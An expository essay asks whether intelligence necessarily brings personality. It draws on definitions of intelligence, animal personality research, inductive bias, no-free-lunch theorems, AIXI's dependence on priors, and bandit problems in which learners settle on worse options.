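# Can There Be Intelligence Without Personality?

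## What is meant by intelligence, personality and individuality

The question of whether there can be intelligence without personality applies to anything that learns, including animals, people and computer programs. If intelligence is the ability to apply past experience to new problems, then anything intelligent has a past, which may give it habits and preferences that an equally able system lacks. Research on the question is spread across several fields. Learning theorists study what a learner must assume before it can generalise. Biologists measure lasting differences between animals of one species, psychologists have argued for a century about how to distinguish intelligence from character, and computer scientists compare neural networks whose training differed only by chance.

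Suppose two people add up many columns of figures with equal speed and accuracy. One goes straight down each column, keeping a running total. The other looks for pairs that make ten and adds the leftover digits last. Their scores don't show this difference, but it may appear again when they meet a new sort of problem, such as a long list of prices. The example raises the questions of whether each person had to develop a settled way of adding and whether their ways had to differ.

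*On the Relation of Intelligence to Efficiency*, a 1915 article on mental testing, describes two people, A and B, who start with the same speed and accuracy, practise equally often and end up equal. A has had the best instruction known, while B has had to find a method alone. Whether they are equally intelligent depends on what "intelligent" means.

### Intelligence as the use of experience

Intelligence here means the ability to use prior experience to solve problems that the solver has not met before. This definition combines two old ideas. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions, including W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience" and W. V. Bingham's "ability of an organism to solve new problems". A longer definition in the collection, by the psychologist Humphreys, includes both ideas, since it describes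 a person acquiring, storing and retrieving information and skills, and then using them in new contexts.

The definition needs to mention both new problems and experience. In *Intelligence?* (1922), the psychologist Lightner Witmer defined intelligence by new problems alone, and added that an old problem stays in some sense new to a person who does not yet know how to solve it. Novelty is therefore relative to the solver. The reference to experience excludes instinct. S. S. Colvin, in a symposium of psychologists from the same period, found "mental adaptability to environment" a good description of intelligence except that it included instinctive adaptations as well as acquired ones. A spider that spins a sound web at its first attempt is well adapted, but it has not drawn on experience.

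Other definitions of intelligence would change the question. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Edwin Boring defined it as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. He called this definition narrow, but saw no other starting point for a rigorous discussion. By his definition, the two adders are equally intelligent if their scores match, however they acquired their skill. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from ten earlier definitions and defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Learning is implicit in this, because nobody can foresee everything those environments will contain. But Legg and Hutter leave the goals open and remark that individuals may have different ones, so two agents could differ in what they pursue before either had learned anything. A definition by experience instead emphasizes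 what learning itself does to a learner.

François Chollet, another researcher in artificial intelligence, made that kind of definition more exact in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation. Skill is the output of intelligence. If two systems start with similar knowledge and go through similar experience, the one that ends with more skill is more intelligent. By this measure A and B in the 1915 example are probably unequal, since B reached the same skill with less help. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the whole notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts it as one manifestation of intelligence. Even on that weaker view,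 systems with equal scores can differ in intelligence.

A definition of intelligence can also settle the question too easily. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) derives four properties from five established definitions: learning from experience, prediction, a grasp of causes, and motivation. Motivation is a disposition, so if it is part of intelligence, some sort of character follows by definition. In a definition that Legg and Hutter reprint, the British psychologist Cyril Burt instead wanted the measurement of intelligence to exclude a child's zeal, interest and industry.

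E. L. Thorndike, who took part in the same symposium as Colvin, thought such a separation workable but rough. He guessed that people sorting human behaviour into intellect, character, skill and temperament would agree in perhaps ninety per cent of cases, but would seldom agree if they tried to make the division absolute. Carefulness and persistence are hard to classify, since a careful solver gets more answers right. The narrow definition still has an advantage here because it leaves motivation out, so if dispositions turn out to accompany intelligence, that is a finding and not a result of the definition.

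### Dispositions, traits and personality

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, such as looking for pairs that make ten when adding numbers. The word doesn't imply feelings or awareness, so even a thermostat has a disposition to switch on the heating when the room is cold. A trait is a disposition that lasts over time and shows across different situations. Looking for shortcuts is a trait of the second adder if it shows in sums, route planning and packing a suitcase, and still does next year.

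A disposition is idiosyncratic when it differs between systems with the same ability. Many dispositions are shared instead. For example, every healthy rat in a laboratory may turn towards the smell of food, so an observer who sees this learns about rats in general but can't use it to distinguish one rat from another. Personality is the set of lasting traits by which one individual differs from others.

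Biologists differ on what counts as personality. The glossary in *Exploiting animal personality to reduce chronic stress in captive fish populations* includes repeatable differences "across time and/or contexts", so a difference that lasts but appears in only one kind of test would qualify. *Personality in Capuchin Monkeys (Sapajus apella)* requires both stability over time and consistency across situations, and the definition of a trait above follows this stricter usage.

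Adolphs and Xu (2024), in *Which animals have personality?*, argue for a stricter definition. They point out that definitions of personality for humans cover how a person thinks, feels and behaves, while definitions for animals usually cover only behaviour. They would reserve the word for creatures whose behaviour is so complex that an observer has to infer several psychological processes to explain it, which on present evidence excludes the sea anemone. In their view, a lasting difference in memory or running speed alone is not a difference in personality. Others who study animals disagree, and psychologists have rival theories of what a trait is. But the point about narrowness matters for the adders, because a single habit with columns of figures is not a personality, however long it lasts.

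### Four claims and three meanings of "necessarily"

The statement that intelligence brings personality with it can mean any of these:

1. Every problem solver has some dispositions.
2. These dispositions differ between equally able problem solvers.
3. The differences are lasting and broad enough to count as personality.
4. The personalities resemble human ones.

Every problem solver has dispositions almost by definition, because solving a kind of problem reliably means doing some things and not others when such a problem arises. This does not imply that equally able solvers differ, since they might all use the same method. If they do differ, the difference may be shallow. The two adders, for example, could swap methods tomorrow, or be alike in every other way.

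Lasting individuality need not take the form of human traits. Psychologists often describe people by five broad dimensions, the "Big Five", which include extraversion. Adolphs and Xu report that researchers found a sixth, dominance, in chimpanzees. Adolphs and Xu also describe an experiment by Forkosh and colleagues, who filmed mice living in groups over several days, extracted 60 features of their behaviour and used an algorithm to find the combinations that best distinguished individual mice. This produced four dimensions, which stayed stable as the mice grew and their companions changed. The method did not require assuming beforehand that mice have human traits such as extraversion. A machine's lasting traits might likewise have no name among the words people use to describe one another.

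The word "necessarily" is just as imprecise. If it means logical necessity, the claim is that intelligence without idiosyncratic dispositions would be a contradiction, and one conceivable exception refutes it. Two copies of the same deterministic program with identical histories would be such an exception, because they would be equally able and would not differ at all.

A more interesting claim would be that anything that learns well from finite data in finite time has to take on dispositions that the data and the task do not dictate, and that can therefore differ in another learner just as good. Such a learner has seen only some of the cases and has to act before it has worked everything out. These limits are part of the subject of intelligence anyway, since Legg and Hutter observe that a system with a very long time could solve hard problems by trying one possible solution after another,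 which might not take much intelligence.

Necessity in practice means that the animals, people and programs that actually exist always, or nearly always, differ. This can be true even if no principle requires it. We have to measure whether it is true, and it could be true of mice but not of pocket calculators.

### Measuring individuality

The usual measure is repeatability, the share of all variation in a behaviour that is due to lasting differences between individuals. MacKay and Haskell (2015), in *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation*, give the formula that most studies of animals use:

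R = V_I / (V_I + V_W)

V_I is the variance between individuals, and V_W is the variance within the same individual from one occasion to the next. R runs from 0, where individuals show no lasting differences, to 1, where each behaves the same way every time and differently from the others.

In an invented example, three mice solve a maze equally well, and an experimenter times how long each one looks around before it sets off, in two trials. Mouse A takes 5 and 15 seconds, mouse B 15 and 25, and mouse C 25 and 35. Each mouse's times are 5 seconds above and below its own average. For each mouse, the squared deviations add up to 50, and dividing by one less than the number of trials gives V_W = 50. The mice's averages are 10, 20 and 30 seconds, which have a variance of 100. Part of that variance comes from differences between trials, which add half of V_W, or 25, to the variance of a two-trial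 average. Subtracting this leaves V_I = 75, so R = 75 / (75 + 50) = 0.6, meaning that three-fifths of the variation comes from lasting differences between the mice.

If the averages had been 15, 20 and 25 seconds, with the same variation of 5 seconds either way, the variance of the averages would be 25. Chance alone would account for all of it, so V_I would be zero. The averages would still differ, but the experimenter would have no evidence that the mice do. In either case, three mice are far too few for a real estimate. Adolphs and Xu similarly argue that when two mice behave differently, researchers would have to study many more before they could attribute the difference to personality.

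*Indication of a personality trait in dairy calves* classes any R above 0.5 as high, so 0.6 would be high; the average for animal behaviour is 0.37. R describes a group in a particular test, so it changes with the group. Adding more varied mice to the sample raises R, even though no single mouse has become more consistent. A low R does not show that individuals lack dispositions. In a group of near-identical robots, each with extremely regular habits, V_I would be almost zero and the little remaining variation would be noise, so R would be low.

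### Three tests for evidence

A difference between two learners is relevant to the question only if the learners are equal in ability and the difference persists over time and carries over to other tasks.

Equal ability is hard to establish because performance depends on the task and the conditions. *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021) treats intelligence as a match between a person, a task and a situation, and gives the example of stress, under which some people do well and others badly. Two people who add equally well in a quiet room may perform differently when they are timed. So equality has to refer to a stated range of tasks and conditions and, if Chollet is right, to similar experience as well. The range has to be limited because almost any difference in method will make one solver faster or slower at something, and someone who kept widening the range until a gap appeared would never find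 two equals to compare.

Measuring persistence requires repeating the same test after an interval, and the length of the interval affects the result. In *Personality in juvenile Atlantic cod ecotypes and implications for fisheries management*, for instance, the repeatability of exploration was 0.80 and 0.56 over short intervals but 0.48 and 0.36 over long ones.

MacKay and Haskell illustrate carry-over with a thought experiment about a newly discovered species. The researchers first repeat a few fixed tests, such as the response to a strange object, and find that each animal responds consistently. Next they vary the test, using other objects, an unfamiliar sound or an unfamiliar human, to see whether the response is specific to one situation. Finally, they compare different kinds of test to see whether animals that are bold towards objects are also aggressive towards intruders. In sticklebacks,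 which are small fish, real observations show such a link. Individuals that are more aggressive than others to intruders in the breeding season also tend to be more aggressive to predators outside it. Such links may not hold in every population of a species. In the thought experiment, two populations of the same species take the same pair of aggression tests, and the scores are correlated in only one of them.

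Personality need not produce the same behaviour in every situation. Adolphs and Xu compare behaviour that stays rigid in every setting to the tremor of Parkinson's disease, which is stable and individual but has a neurological explanation and is not evidence of personality. An extravert acts differently at a party, at a funeral or when tired, but shows a lasting pattern over many occasions.

All of this requires more than one individual. An observer with a single chess program can establish that it trades queens early and avoids closed positions, and can check that it still does so a month later. These are dispositions, perhaps even traits in the sense above, but they may not be idiosyncratic, because every program of that strength might play the same way. MacKay and Haskell say that an animal is more or less aggressive relative to the norm of its population, and a single individual provides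 no norm and no V_I. A program's makers can address this by training it again from the beginning several times and checking whether the new versions also trade queens early.

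## Why every learner needs starting assumptions

If a chess program's makers retrain it from scratch and the new version plays differently, the difference may come from its inductive bias, which exists before training starts. A learner has to prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well, and its inductive bias is whatever produces that preference. The bias need not be a belief. A program that can only fit straight lines to data has a bias towards straight lines, whether or not anyone intended it.

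### Why data do not settle a new case

Suppose Ana is learning which berries are edible. She can check whether a berry is red or green, soft or hard, and sweet-smelling or unscented, which makes eight kinds. She has tried five of them. All four red kinds were edible, and the green, hard, unscented kind was not. She hasn't tried the other three green kinds.

A rule, in this example, is any way of marking each of the eight kinds as edible or inedible, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Ana's five observations eliminate all but eight, one for each way of filling the three gaps:

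| Which berries are edible | Green, soft, unscented | Green, hard, sweet | Green, soft, sweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ones only | no | no | no |
| Red, or both soft and sweet | no | no | yes |
| Red, or hard and sweet | no | yes | no |
| Red or sweet | no | yes | yes |
| Red, or soft and unscented | yes | no | no |
| Red or soft | yes | no | yes |
| Red, or exactly one of soft and sweet | yes | yes | no |
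| Red, soft or sweet | yes | yes | yes |

Every column contains four yeses and four noes. Ana settles on the first rule and leaves green berries alone. Ben has tried the same five kinds but settles on the last rule, that one good sign is enough. Both rules are short and fit everything Ana and Ben have seen, but they give opposite answers for every remaining kind. Trying a sixth kind would not help with the other two. For example, if the green, soft, unscented berry turned out to be edible, four rules would still fit, and they would be evenly split on each of the other two kinds.

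The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no bias cannot generalise beyond its data. It would have to keep every rule that fits the data. Those rules would all give the correct answer for cases it had already seen, but for any other case they would be evenly split between the possible answers, so the learner would have no basis for choosing one. Because it can only remember, it has no intelligence by the definition used here.

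David Hume raised this problem long before computers, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives the example of people who expect bread to nourish them because similar-looking bread has done so before. Hume asked what justifies this expectation. Logic alone does not, because bread could stop nourishing people without any contradiction. The expectation would be justified if nature were known to be uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. But the evidence for uniformity is that nature has been uniform so far, and using that record to predict the future already assumes uniformity. Skillful Reasoning's *Hume's Problem of Induction* explains this circularity in modern terms.

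Even if Ana knew that her world was uniform, she would still have to know which uniform world she lived in. Each row of the table describes one, in which the same kind of berry always has the same effect. In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that past observations always contain several patterns, which continue in incompatible ways.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Mitchell's tied vote gives every surviving rule equal weight. The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to every possible method of learning. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares methods by their errors on cases outside the training data. If every possible rule is equally likely to be the true one, all methods have the same expected error on those cases, which is one half when there are two possible answers.

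*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a short proof for any number of possible answers, k. When all rules are equally likely, each answer for an unseen case has probability 1/k both before and after the data arrive. Any method's answer is therefore wrong with probability (k − 1)/k.

Counting mistakes in the berry example shows the same thing. Ana, who rejects all three untried kinds, makes no mistakes if the first rule in the table is true, one mistake under three of the other rules, two under another three, and three under the last. Her average is 1.5 mistakes out of three, the same as she would expect from tossing coins. Ben's counts are the same, as are those for any other set of three verdicts.

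Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which someone guesses each morning, for three days, whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 ways of basing each guess on the days before, such as expecting more of the same or expecting a change. Each of the 128 is right every day in exactly one history and wrong every day in exactly one other.

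The theorem applies only to cases the learner has not seen before, since memory helps with the rest. It also requires that all mistakes count equally. If eating a poisonous berry is far worse than wasting a good one, Ana does better by being cautious than Ben does by being bold, even when all rules are equally likely, though she has still learned nothing about green berries.

Wolpert's best-known example compares two ways of choosing between learning methods. In cross-validation, the standard approach, a researcher holds back part of the data, tries each candidate method on it and keeps the one that does best. In "anti-cross-validation", the researcher keeps the one that does worst. The theorem implies that anti-cross-validation wins as often as cross-validation, if each win is weighted by its size. Yet Wolpert (2020) remarks in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that it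 is hard to imagine a scientist who would not prefer cross-validation. Wolpert concludes that scientists share an undisputed bias that nobody has managed to express mathematically.

### Is the world a uniform draw?

The usual objection is that not all rules are equally likely in the real world. Drawing a rule at random from the 256 is the same as tossing a separate coin for each kind of berry, and five tosses give no information about the other three. So the theorem's assumption by itself makes learning impossible. George Boole noticed the same thing in 1854 about a bag in which each ball is equally likely to be black or white, since the balls drawn so far give no information about the next. Lattimore and Hutter add that, under a uniform assumption, someone who had seen a blue sky for a thousand years would think a green one just as likely tomorrow.

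Results about search algorithms, which look for the best of many options, also suggest that the assumption is unrealistic. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* considers sets of equally likely problems. All search algorithms perform equally well on average across such a set if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that reshuffling the scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. Suppose the options are places on a map and the scores are their heights. Neighbouring places usually have similar heights, so walking uphill is a good way to find a peak. Reshuffling the heights destroys the hills, so a set that contained every reshuffled map would consist mostly of noise. The paper concludes that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form a set that is closed under permutation.

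Wolpert accepts that the real distribution of problems may be far from uniform, and he does not recommend the uniform one. But he argues that knowing the distribution is not uniform doesn't tell anyone which method to use, since it could favour either Ana or Ben. Averaged over all possible distributions, the methods again perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average treats all distributions as equally likely, which repeats the disputed assumption one level up. They ask why anyone should accept a probability distribution over possible worlds at all.

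They then give a weaker statement that avoids the dispute because it assumes nothing about how common each situation is. For any method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. If all green berries except the hard, unscented kind are edible, Ana gets all three untried kinds wrong and Ben gets them all right. If only red berries are edible, the reverse is true. No method that generalises can do well in both cases, so every learner has a bias that suits it to some problems and not to others.

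Sterkenburg and Grünwald also show that the bias need not be part of the learning algorithm. Many standard algorithms take both data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules chosen by the user. Given the same berries, such an algorithm would behave like Ana with one model and like Ben with another. Theorists can prove that the algorithm makes good use of whichever model it receives, but not that the user chose a good one. The algorithm and model together form a learner that still has a bias, though the user can easily replace the model.

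### A prior that favours short programs

Since some bias is unavoidable, theorists have looked for one that would suit any problem with a pattern. The leading candidate is a preference for simplicity, or Occam's razor. Ray Solomonoff gave it a mathematical form in 1964 as a prior, the probabilities a learner assigns to hypotheses before it sees any data.

Solomonoff's prior measures simplicity by the length of computer programs. "One million ones" is a short description of a very long string of digits, and a short program can print that string. A record of a million coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is called its Kolmogorov complexity. The prior gives each program p the weight 2^−ℓ(p), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and the weight of a string x is the total for all programs whose output begins with x:

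M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

Every extra bit halves a program's weight. A program of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a program of 20 bits about one in a million. When data arrive, the learner discards the programs that contradict them and keeps the relative weights of the rest. Complicated hypotheses remain possible, but they need more evidence before they hold most of the weight.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that under this prior some learners do better than chance, so there is a free lunch, but they call the result extremely weak. They get a stronger result for a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its data. It makes few errors whenever the true rule is simple and the examples are well spread. If the examples are poorly spread, the simplest rule that fits them can be wrong. In one case they describe, a learner must label the sixteen four-digit binary numbers from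 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight numbers sees only the label 0, so its simplest guess is that the label is always 0, which is wrong for all of the other eight. With examples chosen by coin tosses, the learner would very probably find the true rule.

The definition doesn't specify a programming language, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, plays the role of the language. Theorists call the chosen one the reference machine. As an invented example, suppose that on one machine Ana's rule takes 4 bits and Ben's takes 8. Counting only these two programs, Ana's rule has a weight of 1/16 and Ben's 1/256, so Ana's gets 94 per cent of the probability. On a machine with a built-in instruction for "at least one of these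 signs", the lengths could be reversed, and Ben's rule would then get the 94 per cent. The artificial intelligence textbook page *7.6 Limitations*, on artint.info, makes the general point that which hypothesis is simplest depends on the language.

For pure prediction, the choice of machine has a limited effect. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first reads a translator of fixed length, so changing machines lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most the length of the translator. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter if a hypothesis needs a million, but they would outweigh everything else for Ana's and Ben's tiny rules. Lattimore and Hutter also warn that the choice of machine can matter a good deal in small examples.

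The same constant limits mistakes. Suppose a fixed rule produces a sequence of zeros and ones, the shortest program for it has L bits, and a learner always predicts the digit backed by the programs with more total weight. The total weight of all programs is at most 1 at the start. Each time the learner makes a mistake, it discards the programs that were wrong, which held at least half of the remaining weight. It never discards the true program, which has weight 2^−L, so it can make at most L mistakes. On another machine it can make at most L + c. The learner's initial bias may therefore cause many mistakes, but only a finite number.

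### AIXI and its bad priors

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action in 2000. His theoretical agent, AIXI, repeatedly chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total future reward, usually counting later rewards for less. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation can't be completed even in principle. It is useful here because it has no limits of memory or time, so those limits can't explain any peculiarities in its behaviour.

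AIXI is also the top scorer, by construction, on the formal version of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. That version gives a policy π, a complete plan for what to do after any history, the score

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π in environment ν, and w(ν) is that environment's prior weight. AIXI is the policy that maximizes this sum.

For years it was unclear how much AIXI depended on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed legitimate reference machines with disastrous consequences, showing that AIXI can depend completely on which machine is used.

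Their *indifference prior* applies to an agent that maximizes reward over only a fixed number of steps, m. Suppose the agent can go left or right at each step. The specially built machine uses the first m bits of every program to scramble these actions: a 1 swaps left and right at that step, and a 0 leaves the action unchanged. All sequences of m bits have equal weight. With m = 2, whatever two actions the agent chooses, the environment is equally likely to receive left-left, left-right, right-left or right-right. The agent's choices therefore make no difference to its expected reward, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how its designer set it to break ties. The machine has to be built for a particular m, and the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime gets longer.

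The *dogmatic prior* can hold AIXI to almost any policy. It is built around a policy that a computer can carry out, such as "always play the left-hand slot machine". The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call that zero-reward state hell. The environment containing hell has probability 1/(1 + ε), and the usual mixture of environments has probability ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number.

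While the agent follows the policy, both hypotheses predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can shift their probabilities. If it disobeyed, it would expect a reward of 0 from the hell environment and at most 1 from the usual mixture, so the expected value of disobeying is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore obeys as long as the expected value of obeying is greater than ε.

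Suppose ε = 0.05, and the left-hand slot machine pays 0.1 on average while the right-hand one, which AIXI has never tried, pays 0.9. AIXI expects about 0.1 from playing left and at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, from playing right, so it plays left forever. In a similar example, Leike and Hutter have AIXI predict a sequence of bits using a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. AIXI abandons the policy only if the reward it expects from following it falls to almost nothing, because it then has little to lose.

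These constructions also affect the measurement of intelligence. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when the examiner uses a different reference machine. Changing only the examiner's machine can also make an ordinary AIXI score almost 0 while another policy scores almost 1. For any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some choice of machine yields a score close to the maximum.

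A smaller case, with only two environments, shows how weights can reverse a ranking. One policy earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, and another earns 0.3 and 1.0. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the policies score 0.74 and 0.44. Swapping the weights changes the scores to 0.26 and 0.86, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce a tie. So when two systems score equally on a broad measure of intelligence, the tie may depend on how the measure weights its environments, and an examiner with a different but equally defensible prior might find one system far more able.

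### Attempts to tame the prior

The limit on a passive predictor's mistakes does not carry over to AIXI, because an agent chooses what it will see. Someone who predicts tomorrow's weather will see the correct answer whatever they predicted, and each correct answer removes weight from bad hypotheses. One play of the right-hand slot machine would refute the hell hypothesis, but the hypothesis keeps the agent from playing it. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what it would have gained by acting differently.

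A short translator doesn't protect AIXI either. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the ordinary machine's programs on a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.05 takes at most about five extra bits. In prediction, five bits would allow about five more mistakes, but in AIXI they are enough to fix the agent's behaviour for as long as the policy keeps yielding a little reward.

One remedy is to make the agent explore, that is, try options to learn about them even when another looks better now. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) studies an agent that repeatedly draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Leike proved that, as long as the prior does not rule out the true environment, the reward this agent can expect from its current position approaches, on average, the most that any policy could still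 earn from there. But the guarantee takes the agent's position as given, however many mistakes led to it. An agent in an inescapable trap also meets the standard, because every action left to it is equally bad. The question of how a learner's own choices can permanently limit it also arises for learners much more ordinary than AIXI, with modest priors.

Other theorists have tried to justify the prior itself. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend a general bias towards structured environments, arguing that general intelligence would be futile without it, whereas experience suggests it is not. Lattimore and Hutter go further and call the bias towards simplicity universal, because it favours no kind of structure over another. Wolpert answers that choosing Solomonoff's prior is an assumption like any other and is compatible with the no-free-lunch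 theorem. Hume would add that justifying the prior by its past success is circular.

Both sides accept that a learner needs a prior, but they disagree about whether the preference for short programs has a special justification. If it does, we have reason to expect capable learners to resemble one another, because they would all do well to adopt it. But "prefer short programs" describes a family of priors, one for each reference machine, and the dogmatic prior is one of them.

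So the hope of a single correct bias depends on finding a natural machine. The machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors look contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has a definition that excludes them without already favouring some other machine. We could require a natural machine to have a short translator to and from a standard machine, but we would still have to choose the standard.

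In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid this choice by ranking computers by how often they are imitated. Unnatural computers should be hard to imitate, so Müller imagined universal computers imitating one another at random and asked how often each would turn up in the long run. If those frequencies settled down, they would give a ranking that depended on no one's choice. Müller proved that they do not settle down for the set of all computers, and gave a physical reason to think that every other attempt must fail too. Restricting the set may remove some of the arbitrariness, but someone must then choose the restriction.

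Learners can share a prior even if no prior is uniquely correct. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extended AIXI to agents that also predict their own actions, and started these agents from a Solomonoff prior. Under that prior, a world of similar agents is more probable than a world of dissimilar ones, other things being equal, because one description can serve for several agents. This describes what such agents would expect of one another and is not evidence about real agents. Two copies of AIXI with the same reference machine and the same rule for ties would always take the same action given the same history, and designers could arrange this for simpler programs too. Learners that start with different priors may also come to agree if they see enough of the same data.

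Every learner therefore needs a bias, but different learners can share the same one. If Ana and Ben had both begun with a preference for rules that mention a single property, both would leave the green berries alone. Because they began differently, they have opposite dispositions towards the three kinds of berry that neither has tried. In a wood where those kinds do not grow, they will remain equally good foragers, and nothing that happens there will reveal the difference.

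## How a learner's own choices limit what it learns

Ana and Ben disagreed about green berries because they began with different biases. Learners that start with the same bias, follow the same rule and face the same problem can also come to differ, because each learner's choices determine what it sees next. Someone who gives up green berries after one bitter mouthful gets no more evidence about them, so a mistaken belief can last for life.

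### The two-armed bandit

Researchers study this problem with the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A learner faces two levers, A and B. Each pays out at a fixed rate that the learner does not know. In each round, the learner pulls one lever and sees only what that lever pays. Pulling the lever that looks better earns more now, but pulling the other one gives information that may be worth more later. People face the same choice when they pick a restaurant or set a price.

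Suppose A pays a coin with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5. A greedy learner, which never explores, tries each lever once. From then on it pulls whichever has the better average so far and chooses at random if they are level. The first two pulls can turn out in four ways:

| First pull of A | First pull of B | Probability | What the learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays | fails | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | pulls A forever |
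| fails | pays | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | pulls B forever |
| fails | fails | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | chooses at random until one lever pays, then pulls that one forever |
| pays | pays | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | may settle on either |

If A fails and B pays on their first pulls, A's average is 0 and B's stays above 0 however often B fails later, so the learner never pulls A again. One learner in five settles on B, the worse lever, in this way after two pulls. When both levers fail at first, B is the first to pay in 5 cases out of 11, which raises the share of learners who settle on B to about 29 per cent. Some learners whose first pulls both paid will also end up with B after a bad run on A.

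In a thousand copies of this program, about 300 would choose A on every pull after the first two, and about 200 would choose B. The 300 are choosing the better option only by luck. They wrongly estimate that B never pays, just as the 200 wrongly estimate that A never pays.

Learners that settle on B earn less, so the learners are no longer equally good at this task. But if both levers pay with probability 0.5, all the learners earn the same in the long run. After two pulls, a quarter of them will never pull A again and another quarter will never pull B. These preferences are permanent and vary from learner to learner, though a preference for one lever is a very narrow disposition.

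More tries at the start help less than one might expect. If the learner first tries each lever ten times, A will fail all ten times in only about one case in ten thousand, but the learner will still abandon A if its average is low enough for B's to stay above it. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved the first general results on how often this happens. When the two rates are close, the chance that a greedy learner never returns to the better option falls no faster than the inverse square root of the number of initial tries, so four times as many tries may only halve it. This limit no longer applies once there are enough initial tries to tell the two rates apart.

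In their model, each customer reads all the earlier reviews of two products, buys the one that looks better and adds a review, so the crowd of customers behaves like one greedy learner. The crowd can settle on the worse product even if customers are pessimistic or moderately optimistic about products with few reviews. Since they all read the same reviews, any lasting differences would be between crowds rather than between customers in the same crowd.

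In all these cases the options are unrelated, so pulling B gives no information about A. Suppose instead that the learner knows one lever has an average reward of 0.6 and the other 0.5, but not which is which. After many pulls of B, even a greedy learner would infer that B is the 0.5 lever and switch to A. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the exact condition under which greedy learners succeed in the long run when they know how the options are related. When that condition holds, the problem is so easy that almost any other method succeeds too.

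### When it is right to stop learning

Even a learner that plans ahead perfectly can settle on the worse option, so this failure need not reflect a lack of intelligence, as it may seem to in a greedy learner, which is short-sighted. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who does not know how many customers will buy at each of several prices. Each price is like a lever, and the seller wants the greatest total profit, with later profits counting for less than present ones. Rothschild proved that even the best possible plan can leave the seller with the worse price forever. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, credit Rothschild with naming this outcome "incomplete learning".

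An invented example shows why. The learner knows that B pays a coin with probability 0.5. A is equally likely to be sound or broken. It pays a coin with probability 0.6 if it is sound and never pays if it is broken. A coin in the next round is worth 90 per cent of a coin now.

A first pull of A is worth making. It pays with probability 0.3, so it costs the learner 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 coins on average. If it pays, A must be sound, and the learner gains an extra 0.1 coins in every later round, worth a total of 0.9 coins today. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 coins, more than the cost of 0.2.

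If that pull fails, the probability that A is sound drops to 0.29. A second pull would cost 0.33 coins on average, and the expected gain would be only 0.26 even if the pull were certain to reveal whether A is sound. The learner therefore abandons A forever, which is its best decision.

When A is sound, 60 per cent of these perfect planners keep it and 40 per cent settle on B. They all had the same prior and followed the same optimal plan, so the split does not reflect a difference in ability. More patient learners make this mistake less often. If a coin in the next round is worth 99 per cent of a coin now, the learner gives up on A only after three failures in a row, which happens to 6.4 per cent of learners when A is sound. But as long as later coins count for less, some number of failures will make the learner give up on A. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous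 Data in Dynamic Allocation*, traced incomplete learning to this discounting in a more general model. The "endogenous data" of their title are data that depend on the learner's own choices.

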